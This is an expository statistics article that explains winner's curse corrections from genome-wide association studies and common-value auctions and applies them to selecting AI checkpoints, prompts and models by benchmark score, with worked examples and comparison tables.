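# Winner's Curse Corrections from Genetics and Auctions, Applied to Selecting AI Checkpoints, Prompts and Models

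## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

When a winner is selected by a noisy measurement, its measured value tends to exceed its true value, because selection favours lucky errors. This is called the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers described it in 1971 among companies bidding for offshore oil leases. About thirty years later, geneticists encountered it when the top DNA variants from large searches repeatedly showed weaker effects when measured again. Both fields developed corrections. People who build AI systems have the same problem when they score many versions of a system on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), keep the version with the highest score, and report that score as its ability.

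Suppose a developer saves sixteen copies of a language model, called checkpoints, during training. The developer tests them all on the same 500 questions, and the best gets 368 right, or 73.6%. Suppose also that training had stopped helping by the first checkpoint, and that all sixteen have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that each would answer 70% of an unlimited supply of such questions correctly. The developer should then expect the best score to be about 73.6%, which is 3.6 percentage points above the true accuracy of every checkpoint.

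A checkpoint's score on 500 questions is its true accuracy plus a sampling error, because the share of those questions it answers correctly will differ slightly from its long-run share. For a true accuracy p and n questions, the error has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), which is 2.05 percentage points (pp) for 70% and 500 questions. About one score in six is more than 2.05 pp too high, and about as many are more than 2.05 pp too low. These errors average zero over many tests, so the score of a checkpoint that the developer chooses before seeing any scores is unbiased.

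Even if each checkpoint's score is right on average, the highest score tends to be too high. Suppose two checkpoints are both truly at 70%, and each scores either 72% or 68% with equal chance, independently of the other. Three of the four equally likely outcomes include a 72%, so the higher score averages 71%. With sixteen such checkpoints, the top score falls below 70% only when all sixteen errors are negative, which happens roughly one time in 65,000. More generally, the maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the highest score is never below the highest of the average scores. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses this argument for firms that run randomized experiments on several versions of a product and deploy the best performer.

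The 500 questions here are the selection set, the items whose scores decide the choice. Inflation is the winner's measured score minus its true score on the same population of tasks, in this case 3.6 pp. A model may also do worse in use because its users' questions differ from the benchmark's, but that drop isn't part of inflation, and no winner's curse correction accounts for it.

### The normal model

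Real checkpoints are seldom equally good, so a high score is usually part merit and part luck. The standard way to separate the two is to treat both as normally distributed. Let K candidates (a candidate is any one of the things under comparison) have true values with standard deviation s around some group mean, and let the errors have standard deviation e. The measured scores then have standard deviation √(s² + e²). The reliability of the scores is

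h² = s² / (s² + e²),

which is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences.

If a candidate measures d points above the group mean, its true value lies on average only h²·d above it, and the other (1 − h²)·d is luck. The best of K measured scores lies on average κ_K·√(s² + e²) above the mean, where κ_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution: about 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. Putting these together,

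expected inflation = (1 − h²) · √(s² + e²) · κ_K.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a version of this effect for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best. They point out that half of the result is an equation that animal and plant breeders used long before AI, R = h²S. If the parents chosen for breeding exceed the population average by S, their offspring exceed it by R, which is only a fraction h² of S.

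For the sixteen equal checkpoints, s and h² are both zero, and the inflation is 1.77 × 2.05, or about 3.6 pp. If the checkpoints have a true spread s equal to e, then h² is one half, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 2.90 pp, and the inflation is about 2.6 pp. With a true spread of twice e, it is about 1.6 pp. Real differences lower the inflation because the winner's rank then depends more on its true performance.

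Adding candidates makes matters worse, but slowly, as the values of κ_K show. Adding questions helps more. If the developer with s equal to e had used 2,000 questions rather than 500, the inflation would have dropped from 2.6 pp to 0.8. (A common shortcut replaces κ_K with √(2 ln K). Hu and Tang warn that it holds only for large K, and for sixteen candidates it gives 2.35, which would turn the 3.6 pp into 4.8.)

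The formula assumes that errors are independent across candidates, but checkpoints from one training run tend to miss the same questions. This shared error moves all their scores together without helping any of them to win, so 3.6 pp is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The assumption of normality is a smaller worry, at least on the evidence so far. Hu and Tang took rewritten instructions that they had scored on 600 questions and randomly split the questions into a small selection set and a remainder. They chose the best rewrite on the selection set, then measured how much of its lead over the other rewrites survived on the remaining questions. The normal model, with their estimates of the noise and the spread, predicted the surviving fraction with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings. Using the actual distribution of effects cut that error to 0.034. The normal model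 tended to overestimate the surviving fraction when a few rewrites were disastrous, because a few extreme values enlarge s without making the ordinary candidates easier to tell apart.

### The same problem in genetics and in auctions

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches the genome for places associated with a trait such as height or diabetes. It tests SNPs, which are positions where people differ by a single letter of DNA. For each of up to several million SNPs, researchers estimate an effect size, the strength of the association. For a disease, this is usually an odds ratio, where 1 means no association, or its logarithm. The estimate divided by its standard error is the z-score. Testing a million unrelated SNPs at the ordinary 5% level would yield about 50,000 false hits, so researchers usually report only SNPs with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 5% divided by a million.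 This threshold corresponds to a z-score of about 5.45 in either direction.

A scan of about 2,000 people with type 1 diabetes and 3,000 without picked out ten SNPs, and a follow-up study tested them again in 4,000 new patients and 5,000 new controls. *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* (Bowden and Dudbridge, 2009) compares the results. All ten odds ratios fell. The top-ranked SNP went from 1.37 to 1.16, and another went from 1.33 to 1.00, which means no association, though one barely moved (1.30 to 1.28). In a similar comparison for Crohn's disease, two of eleven SNPs had slightly stronger associations in the follow-up, so the first estimates are too high on average but not in every case. More data reduce the inflation, as in the checkpoint example. In the simulations in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023), a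 smaller proportion of reported SNPs had badly overestimated effects when studies included 300,000 people instead of 30,000.

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each bidder has only a signal, a private and noisy estimate of that worth. The usual example is the oil under a stretch of seabed, which is worth roughly the same to every company, though each relies on its own geologists to estimate it. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, traces the idea to the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who claimed in 1971 that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases "year after year". They argued that a company tends to win the leases it has overvalued, even if its estimates are right on average. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) turned this explanation into a formal model and found that it held well beyond oil.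 Many economists doubted, however, that the oil companies had really made this mistake.

The effect is easy to produce in a classroom. Kagel describes an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson in which MBA students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8.00. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. A few extreme bids caused much of the overpayment, so the experiment is better evidence that winners overpay than of how much they overpay.

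Kagel also notes that economists use "winner's curse" to mean two things. The first is the mistake of a bidder who ignores what winning implies and loses money. The second is the gap between a bidder's naive estimate of an item's value and its expected value given that the bidder has won. This gap exists even when the bidder allows for it and bids low enough to profit. Only the second meaning applies to genetics and AI evaluation.

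In the normal model, a common-value auction is the case where s is zero. All the signals estimate the same value, so they differ only because of error, as with the sixteen equal checkpoints. Bowden and Dudbridge note that SNPs differ from this auction setting because their true effects vary, but add that some bias remains whenever information about the effects is incomplete.

An auction also has rivals, so a bidder, who sees only one signal, has to reason about what the others hold and how they will bid. A developer with sixteen checkpoints sees all sixteen scores, and no checkpoint changes its behaviour in response to another's. When one chooser compares noisy estimates and takes the highest, decision analysts call the problem the optimizer's curse. The name comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University. Their simplest case has three options, each worth exactly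 zero, and estimates with a standard error of one. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average, which is κ_3.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. In a *Correction to* that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that when the true values lie one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the right option 73% of the time. At two standard errors these figures become 0.21 and 92%, and at three, 0.07 and 98%. Because of a simulation error, the original paper put the disappointment at one standard error at only 0.22, so the problem is more persistent than that paper suggested. *The projack*, a 2015 paper on ranking bias, re-examines a psoriasis scan that shows a similar pattern. All ten of the reported odds ratios moved closer to 1 in a larger replication, but the highest, 2.78, shrank comparatively little, since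 an effect that large can rank first without much luck.

The parts of the three settings line up as follows.

| | Genetic study | Oil-lease auction | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a SNP | one bidder's estimate of the lease | a checkpoint, training run, prompt or model |
| Noise | which people happened to be in the study | error in the geological estimate | which questions happened to be in the selection set |
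| Selection rule | smallest p-value, or any p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ | highest bid | highest score |
| Who bears the cost of the error | researchers who plan a replication too small to find the effect; users of genetic risk scores | the winning bidder, in money | whoever deploys the model expecting the reported score |

### Ranking bias and threshold bias

Geneticists have found it useful to make a distinction that the row of selection rules doesn't show. A SNP can be reported in a paper because it ranked highest or because it passed a cut-off, and these two kinds of selection inflate its estimate in different ways. Forde and colleagues take the distinction from Dudbridge and Newcombe (2019), but Bowden and Dudbridge had already drawn it in 2009.

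Ranking bias comes from ordering candidates by score. It occurs even without a cut-off, and it affects the second and third candidates as well as the first, because each probably ranked that high partly by luck. The sixteen checkpoints' scores have only ranking bias.

Threshold bias comes from selecting a result because it passed a cut-off, and it can occur with only one candidate. Dudbridge and Newcombe call it selection bias and Bowden and Dudbridge call it significance bias, but "threshold bias" is harder to confuse with the other biases. Hu and Tang work out a case with a single candidate. A developer tries one rewrite of a prompt already in use and adopts it only if it scores higher than the old prompt. The rewrite is truly worse by exactly one standard error of the measured difference. Over all such trials, the measured difference is unbiased. But the rewrite passes in only about one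 trial in six, and in those trials the measured difference exceeds the true one by 1.53 standard errors on average. If the standard error is 2 pp, a rewrite that lowers accuracy by 2 pp is adopted with an average apparent gain of about 1 pp.

The size of the threshold bias depends on how close the true value is to the cut-off. A SNP with a true z-score of 10 will pass a cut-off of 5.45 almost every time, so we learn almost nothing about its error from the fact that it passed. A SNP with a true z-score of 4 passes only when noise raises its estimate substantially. Ranking bias also depends on how many other candidates there are and how close they come. Forde and colleagues therefore observe that a method that uses only one SNP and the cut-off can address only threshold bias, while correcting ranking bias requires the estimates for all the SNPs, including those that didn't pass.

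GWAS reports usually contain both biases, because researchers apply the threshold and then discuss the top hits. Many AI workflows also contain both, for instance when a developer generates several prompts, picks the best, and adopts it only if it scores higher than the one in use.

### Three questions about a winner

Berman and colleagues separate three questions that a chooser who knows the top score is too high may still have: how good the chosen candidate is, how good the best candidate in the pool is, and how much the chooser lost by not picking the best one.

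In the checkpoint example with s equal to e, suppose the sixteen true accuracies have a mean of 70%. The winner's measured score then averages 75.12%. The true accuracy of that chosen checkpoint averages 72.56%, and the true accuracy of the best checkpoint, which is often a different one, averages 73.62%. On average, the measured score therefore overstates the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 2.56 pp, which is the inflation, and the best checkpoint's by 1.50 pp. Berman and colleagues call these the selective and the global winner's curse, respectively. The difference between them, 1.06 pp, is the regret, which is the true score of the best candidate minus the true score of the chosen one. The selective curse minus the global curse equals the regret in every trial, whatever the distributions.

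When all sixteen checkpoints are equally good, inflation is at its largest, 3.6 pp, but regret is zero because no choice is wrong. In that case, the developer does harm only by publishing the luckiest checkpoint's score, not by choosing it. As the true spread grows, regret rises, to about 1.1 pp when s equals e, and then falls, to about 0.8 pp when s is twice e, because the best candidate becomes easier to recognise. Regret depends only on which candidate the developer picks, so changing the reported score doesn't affect it.

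Most of the corrections from genetics are meant to estimate the first of these quantities, the true value of the chosen candidate. Bowden and Dudbridge cite a theoretical result that there is no unbiased estimate of the top-ranking effect that uses only the data that produced the ranking, which here is the selection set. No formula can turn the sixteen scores into an estimate that is right on average for every possible set of true accuracies. A developer who has only those scores can reduce the inflation by assuming something about the candidates or the noise. Otherwise, the developer needs new questions.

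## Correcting for having passed a threshold

Threshold bias is the easier of the two biases to correct. The usual method, conditional likelihood, needs only an estimate, its standard error and the cut-off, so a reader can apply it to a single published result. It finds the true value that makes the estimate most likely, given that nobody would have reported an estimate below the cut-off.

Let z be an estimate divided by its standard error, also called its z-score, and let μ be the true effect divided by the same standard error. Before any selection, z is normally distributed around μ with a standard deviation of 1. If researchers report only values above a cut-off c, the reported values follow a truncated normal distribution, which is the part of the original curve above c, rescaled to have an area of 1. Its mean is higher than μ, and the difference is the threshold bias.

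Forde and colleagues trace the method through several papers. Garner derived the truncated normal distribution for GWAS estimates and argued that replications were failing because researchers had planned them around exaggerated effects. For studies that compare patients with healthy controls, Zöllner and Pritchard (2007) wrote an algorithm that searches for the genotype frequencies and disease risks that best explain the data, given that the SNP reached significance. This greatly reduced the bias, though the estimates came out slightly too low. Zhong and Prentice worked directly with the log odds ratio in *Bias-reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios in genome-wide association studies*. Ghosh, Zou and Wright (2008) gave a method in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* that needs only the effect estimate and standard error that statistical software prints, so others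 can correct a published study without its original data.

Their likelihood for the true effect is

L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(−c + μ) + Φ(−c − μ)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The numerator measures how well μ explains the observed z. The denominator is the probability that a SNP with effect μ passes at all. It has two terms because geneticists report strong associations in either direction.

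Ghosh and colleagues took three estimates from this curve. The first is the maximum, the μ with the highest likelihood. The second is the mean, found by rescaling the curve to an area of 1 and treating it as a probability distribution for μ. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* (So, Yip and Sham, 2010) points out that a Bayesian who began with no preference among values of μ would get the same number. The third is the average of the first two, because the maximum is more accurate when the true effect is close to zero and the mean is more accurate for larger effects. Zhong and Prentice instead used the median, choosing the μ for which half of all passing results would fall below the observed z. Their best-performing estimator averaged a corrected estimate with the raw one.

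### A worked example

A developer usually cares only about improvements, which makes the cut-off one-sided and removes the second term from the denominator. Suppose the cut-off is 1.96 and two results pass it with z-scores of 2.2 and 5. Their maximum-likelihood estimates are −1.75 and 4.996, respectively.

The likelihood is highest where the mean of the truncated distribution equals the observed value. A candidate with no effect passes this cut-off 2.5% of the time, with an average z-score of 2.34 when it passes. A z-score of 2.2 is below that average, so a negative effect explains it better than a zero effect. Candidates with negative effects rarely pass, but this doesn't lower their likelihood because the method takes passing as given. The correction barely changes the z-score of 5 because a candidate that strong almost always passes.

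Between these two cases, the corrected value changes much faster than the original result. A result of 2.5 becomes 1.03, and a result of 3 becomes 2.52. Results of 2.2 and 2.5 differ by much less than the noise in either, but their corrected values are 2.8 apart.

The two-sided formula corrects less near the cut-off, because a candidate with a strongly negative effect would usually have passed with a negative z-score. For z = 2.2, it gives a maximum of 0.64, a mean of 1.33 and an average of the two of 0.99. For z = 5, all three estimates are above 4.9.

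### How well it works on genetic data

Forde and colleagues tested the three estimators on simulated and real data. They simulated scans of a million SNPs in 30,000 or 300,000 people, and varied how many SNPs affect the trait and how strongly. At the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, conditional likelihood often gave worse estimates than no correction, especially in the larger samples.

The real data came from about 333,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database, and covered three traits: body mass index (BMI), height and type 2 diabetes. The people were split at random into two halves, with a separate GWAS run on each. One half served as the discovery study, and the estimates from the other half, which had played no part in the selection, stood in for the true effects. Swapping the halves gave six datasets. The table shows each estimator's mean squared error over the significant SNPs,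 divided by that of the raw estimates, so a value above 1 means the correction increased the error.

| Dataset | Maximum | Mean | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI, first half | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| BMI, second half | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Diabetes, first half | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Diabetes, second half | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Height, first half | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Height, second half | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

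In five of the six datasets, at least one of the estimators did worse than no correction, and in four of them all three did. The diabetes rows deserve little weight, because only two and four SNPs remained there once the researchers had removed those that merely duplicated a neighbour's signal. The height rows rest on about 70,000 significant SNPs each, and there every version of the method did harm. (Methods that use all the SNPs at once did better on height and BMI.)

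Forde and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that conditional likelihood overcorrects z-scores just above the threshold. At the genome-wide cut-off of 5.45, the maximum-likelihood version reduces a z-score of 5.5 to about 0.4, while 6 becomes 4.6 and 7 becomes 6.8. A correction to 0.4 implies that the SNP has almost no effect and reached 5.5 through extraordinary luck. But a million unrelated SNPs with no effect would produce a hit this strong in only about one scan in twenty. For a trait like height, most SNPs at 5.5 must have real effects not much smaller than their z-scores suggest. Conditional likelihood can't use this information because it corrects each SNP separately.

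The second reason is that the correction adds variance. Where it is steep, a small change in z causes a large change in the corrected value, so the correction magnifies the noise. In the one-sided example, a candidate whose true effect is exactly 1.96 has a 29% chance, if it passes, of scoring between 1.96 and 2.34, where the corrected value is below zero.

The method does better when inflation is severe. With a looser threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, all three estimators beat the raw estimates on all six datasets. A much larger share of the SNPs that pass this threshold do so by luck. In the first BMI dataset, the share with effects overestimated by more than 1.96 standard errors in the discovery half rose from 23% to 34%.

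Soave, Hayalioglu and Sun (2025), in *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis*, also found conditional likelihood useful when inflation was severe. Rare variants occur in too few people to test separately, so researchers test all those in a gene together. The simulated gene had eleven variants, four of which affected the trait, and the sample was only 321 people. The test reached significance in 26% of 2,000 runs. The true average effect was 0.30, but the raw estimate averaged 0.67 in the significant runs. Conditional likelihood reduced this average to 0.36 but raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.25. Despite this added noise, the typical error, which combines bias and variance, fell from about 0.40 to 0.26.

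They also found that the bias in each variant's estimated effect depends on the test that selected the gene. One kind of test sums the variants' signed signals, and another sums their squares. In one version of the simulation, three of the variants raised the trait and the fourth lowered it. Selection by the signed sum exaggerated the three positive effects but shrank the negative one from a true −0.93 to an average estimate of −0.51, while selection by the sum of squares exaggerated all four. A correction therefore has to match the selection test. Similarly, if a developer adopts a checkpoint because its average over several benchmarks passed a threshold, but the checkpoint truly got worse on one of them, the measured loss on that benchmark will tend to be too small.

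### Conditioning on having come first

Often the developer has no fixed cut-off and simply takes the candidate with the highest score. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) extends the conditional approach to this case. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner's score follows a normal distribution truncated at the runner-up's score, which takes the place of c. The paper's point estimate uses the same median rule as Zhong and Prentice's, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. Its confidence intervals contain the winner's true value at least 95% of the time, whichever candidate wins.

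When two candidates nearly tie, these intervals can become extremely long. Suppose sixteen checkpoints have independent errors with a standard error of 2 pp, and the best answers one more question correctly out of 500 than the runner-up, scoring 73.2% against 73.0%. A winner with a true accuracy of 60%, or even 40%, would very rarely score above 73%, and when it did, it would score only just above. A narrow win therefore suggests that the true value is low but gives little information about how low it is. The point estimate is 59.5%, and the lower end of the 95% interval is below zero. Andrews and colleagues note that these intervals have infinite expected length.

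Projection, a cruder method, widens the ordinary intervals until all sixteen would cover their true values at once, so the winner's is covered too. It never gives an absurd interval, but the interval is too wide when one candidate is clearly ahead. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid of the two methods. It first builds a very wide projection interval, with 99.5% coverage, then applies the conditional method while also assuming that the true value lies inside that interval, with a small adjustment for the 0.5% of cases in which it doesn't. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains why this works: on that assumption no score is far from its true value, so the conditional interval can't become extremely wide. The table gives 95% intervals for the near-tie and for a clear win.

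| Method | Winner 73.2%, runner-up 73.0% | Winner 79.0%, runner-up 73.0% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.3 to 77.1 | 75.1 to 82.9 |
| Conditional | below 0 to 75.3 | 74.9 to 82.9 |
| Projection | 67.3 to 79.1 | 73.1 to 84.9 |
| Hybrid | 66.0 to 75.4 | 74.8 to 83.0 |

Andrews and colleagues tried the methods on two sets of real data. The first came from JOBSTART, a trial of job training for American school dropouts at thirteen sites. One site, in San Jose, raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, and the US government tried to copy its programme at twelve new sites. Earnings at those sites fell by $1,135. Simulations based on the trial suggested that the estimated effect at the best-performing of thirteen such sites would be too high nearly 90% of the time. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate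 by $3 at most, which means the winner's curse can't explain the failed replication.

In the second application, they picked the neighbourhoods with the best estimated prospects for poor children in each of fifty American urban areas. Many neighbourhoods had similar estimates, so the corrections mattered far more. The average estimated gain in children's adult income rank was 12.25 percentile points without correction, 10.27 with the hybrid method and 8.19 with the conditional one. The intervals averaged 1.13, 3.58 and 21.46 points wide, respectively.

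The hybrid has drawbacks too. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that its guarantee holds only on average over the candidates that might have won, and no longer for each particular winner. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) shows that a guarantee for each winner is strictly stronger, but a developer who will deploy whichever checkpoint wins usually needs only the average one. A more practical drawback is that the hybrid intervals were wider than necessary in simulations by Berman and colleagues. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the hybrid also never quite returns to the uncorrected interval when the winner is obvious, as the last column of the table shows. In the simulations in *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), its width varied a good deal between datasets, though less than the conditional interval's did.

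### Rules that developers fix in advance

Conditional likelihood suits a developer who sets a rule before seeing any scores, such as "adopt the new prompt if it beats the old one by at least 2 points". Suppose the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points. The maximum-likelihood correction then reduces a measured gain of 5 points to 4.9, a gain of 3 to 1.4 and a gain of 2.7 to zero, and it turns a gain of 2.4 into a loss of 2.9. The method did badly near the threshold in genetics, so the last figure isn't a reliable estimate. It's safer to conclude that a measured gain just above the threshold gives little information about the size of the true gain.

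Another such rule is "announce the model only if it sets a new record". *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. The benchmark's top score rose thirteen times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Using resampling, the paper estimates that the leading score is about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the thirteen rises were smaller than that. Conditional likelihood would make a much larger correction. With a standard error of 1.8 points and the old record as a fixed cut-off, it would place a model that broke the record by 0.8 points about 2.7 points below that record. This is too pessimistic, because it ignores the error that the two models share.

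The old score in such a rule often has a winner's curse too, because the developer chose the current model for its high score on the same questions. This makes the threshold too high, so the new model's measured gain tends to be too small. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use this to build a safe rule for updating a model. They count the questions that only the new model gets right and those that only the old model gets right. If the two models were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either one. Under the rule, the developer adopts the new model only if it wins so many of these questions that chance alone would produce at least as many wins no more than 5% of the time.

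Chen and Li prove that when an update brings no improvement, this rule adopts it at most 5% of the time, whichever checkpoint had won earlier and however strongly the candidates' errors are correlated. In trials on two language tasks, models chosen by the rule were 1.9 and 16.8 percentage points more accurate than models given every update. The rule was no more accurate than a test on new questions with the same budget. It also doesn't estimate the size of the gain, which conditional likelihood is designed to do.

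Conditional likelihood assumes that scores are nearly normal, that the amount of noise is known, that the selection rule is known and that no attempts went unreported. AI evaluation usually comes close to meeting the first two assumptions. Scores on several hundred questions are close to normal unless accuracy is near 0% or 100%. The approximation is riskier on small question sets, and Chen and Li found that tests based on it approve too many useless updates. A developer with question-by-question results can estimate the noise, including the errors that candidates share, but the estimate will be too low if many questions are variants of one another.

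The need to know the selection rule is a more serious problem. Developers often look at the scores before deciding what counts as an improvement, or weigh the score against cost and speed, so there is no definite cut-off to put into the formula. Xu, Thomadsen and their co-authors add that this kind of inference needs a separate derivation for each selection rule, so a correction for one rule doesn't carry over to another.

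Developers probably break the fourth assumption most often. The formula fails when they try many candidates and report only the best as though it had been the only one. Suppose a developer writes twenty new prompts, all exactly as good as the old one, and applies the 2-point rule to the best of them. If their measurement errors are independent, the best prompt passes 85% of the time, compared with 9% for a single prompt, and its measured gain when it passes averages 3.0 points. The correction reduces a gain of 3.0 to 1.4, but the true gain is zero. Automated prompt search, which keeps each rewrite that scores better and then rewrites it again, can make hundreds of such attempts on the same questions. The formula still holds if developers test each candidate once against a fixed bar and report every one that passes, even if they never mention the failures.

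## Shrinking scores toward the rest of the pool

Conditional likelihood ignores the other candidates' scores, but these are informative. If fifteen sibling checkpoints all score between 68% and 72% and a sixteenth scores 76%, part of the sixteenth's lead is probably luck, whatever rule the developer used to pick it.

Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper, which named the optimizer's curse, also proposed a remedy that uses this kind of information. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about that paper, quotes the method. The chooser first specifies a prior (a probability distribution for the candidates' true values) and how noisy the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines these with the observed estimates to give a posterior distribution for each true value. The chooser then ranks the candidates by posterior mean and expects the winner's true value to be near its posterior mean, not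 its raw score.

If the prior and the noise model are right, the winner's true value equals its posterior mean on average. A posterior mean is right on average for a given set of scores, which the chooser knows. Those scores also determine the winner, so picking it adds no bias. A raw score is instead right on average for a given true value, which the chooser doesn't know.

Suppose a developer compares three prompts and knows from experience that the true accuracies of such prompts average 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 pp. Each score has a standard error of 2 pp, so the reliability h² is one half and each posterior mean lies halfway between the score and 70%. Scores of 74%, 71% and 68% become 72%, 70.5% and 69%. Over many such comparisons, the best raw score averages 72.4%, while the winner's true accuracy and its posterior mean both average 71.2%. The order of the prompts stays the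 same because all three scores are equally noisy.

The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 pp. If the developer believes it is 4 pp, the reported value is still 0.7 pp too high on average, and if the developer believes it is 1 pp, the value is 0.7 pp too low. A prior mean that is 4 pp too low makes every posterior mean 2 pp too low.

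Smith and Winkler's hierarchical prior reduces the last of these risks by treating the group mean as uncertain too. The scores then shrink toward a value between the prior mean and the pool's average. If the developer's guess of 70% has its own standard deviation of 2 pp, the three prompts' scores, which average 71%, shrink toward 70.6%, and the winner's estimate becomes 72.3%.

Readers of the essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and that the revised estimates still depend on earlier judgments that may be mistaken. This seems fair to me when there are three candidates and no track record, but with a million candidates, the prior can largely be estimated from the data.

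### Estimating the prior from the data

Geneticists use empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from all the candidates' own measurements. Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean without even working out the prior:

E(μ|z) = z + d/dz log p(z)

Here z is a SNP's z-score, μ is its true effect in the same units, and p(z) is the density of observed z-scores across all SNPs. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), by the statistician Bradley Efron, traces the first report of the formula to Robbins in 1956.

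The derivation takes three lines. Let π(μ) be the unknown distribution of true effects, and let φ be the standard normal density, whose derivative is φ′(x) = −x·φ(x). Then

p(z) = ∫ φ(z − μ) π(μ) dμ

p′(z) = ∫ (μ − z) φ(z − μ) π(μ) dμ

p′(z) / p(z) = E(μ|z) − z.

The last line holds because dividing by p(z) turns the integral into the average of μ − z over all SNPs with that z-score. The left side is the slope of log p(z), which gives the formula. If the true effects are normal with mean zero, the formula reduces to multiplying z by h², as in the normal model.

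The slope measures how fast z-scores become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that in a scan for height, z-scores near 6 are 60% as common as z-scores near 5. The slope between them is about log 0.6, or −0.51, so a z-score of 5.5 shrinks to about 5.0. In a scan with no real effects, z-scores near 6 would be only 0.4% as common as those near 5. The slope would be −5.5, and the same z-score would shrink to zero. Conditional likelihood reduces the 5.5 to about 0.4 in both scans because it doesn't use the other z-scores in the scan.

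Researchers don't know p(z), so they have to estimate it. Forde and colleagues describe a procedure that Ferguson and co-workers published in 2013:

1. Divide the range from the lowest to the highest z-score into bins of equal width and count the SNPs in each.
2. Fit a smooth curve (a cubic spline) to the logarithm of the expected counts by Poisson regression, using a standard criterion to decide how flexible the curve may be.
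3. Find the slope of the curve at each SNP's z-score numerically and add it to the z-score.

If researchers knew the true p(z), no other method would have a lower mean squared error over all the SNPs. The correction also doesn't depend on the significance threshold, so they don't need to know exactly how the hits were selected.

### The false-discovery-rate shortcut

*A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse* (Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues, 2016) offers a quicker method that needs no curve fitting. Correcting for the winner's curse moves z-scores toward zero, much as correcting for multiple tests moves p-values toward one. The method therefore converts each z-score to a p-value, adjusts the p-values for the false discovery rate (the expected share of reported hits that are false), and converts the results back to z-scores with their original signs.

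The usual adjustment multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank, then keeps the adjusted values in the same order as the originals. A z-score of 5.5 has a p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁸. If it is the strongest result among a million SNPs, the adjusted p-value is 0.038, which corresponds to a z-score of 2.1. If 999 SNPs rank above it, the adjusted z-score is 4.1. Like Tweedie's formula, this method shrinks a strong result less when many other SNPs also have strong results.

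The method best suits candidates that a developer compares with an existing system, because it needs a point that means "no effect". In the earlier case of twenty new prompts that were all as good as the old one, conditional likelihood reduced the best measured gain from 3.0 points to 1.4. If the other p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this method raises that gain's p-value from 0.046 to 0.91 and reduces the gain to about 0.2 points. But if the old prompt scores low by chance, all twenty measured gains are too large, and the adjustment can treat them as real improvements.

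### Results on genetic data

Forde and colleagues tested these methods on the same UK Biobank halves they used for conditional likelihood. They changed Ferguson's procedure because it sometimes failed to lower the estimates. One change makes the log density a straight line beyond the ten most extreme z-scores on each side, so the correction there is constant. Another forces the fitted density to fall steadily away from its peak. The table shows mean squared error over the significant SNPs, divided by that of the raw estimates.

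| Dataset | Empirical Bayes, straight tails | Empirical Bayes, steadily falling density | False-discovery-rate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI, first half | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| BMI, second half | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Height, first half | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Height, second half | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

All of these are improvements. At the looser threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the empirical Bayes and false-discovery-rate methods cut the error by an average of 65 to 70% across all six datasets. Forde and colleagues found that none of them was clearly best.

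Tweedie's formula is least reliable in the far tail, where the winners are. Few SNPs have extreme z-scores, so the slope there is hard to estimate. Neighbouring SNPs also tend to be inherited together, so one strong signal can appear as a cluster of high z-scores, which the curve-fitting step may fit as a bump in the density. The slope is positive on the side of the bump nearer zero, so the formula raises estimates there that it should lower.

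The corrections can fail when there are too few independent signals, as they did in the diabetes data. In the first half, 31 SNPs passed the usual threshold, but they represented only a couple of independent signals. Of the 31, 29 had larger effects in the other half, so every correction made the estimates worse. The error was 3.7 times that of the raw estimates for both the straight-tailed version and the false-discovery-rate method, and 1.1 times for the steadily falling version. In the second half, all 76 significant SNPs had smaller effects when retested, and most of the corrections helped.

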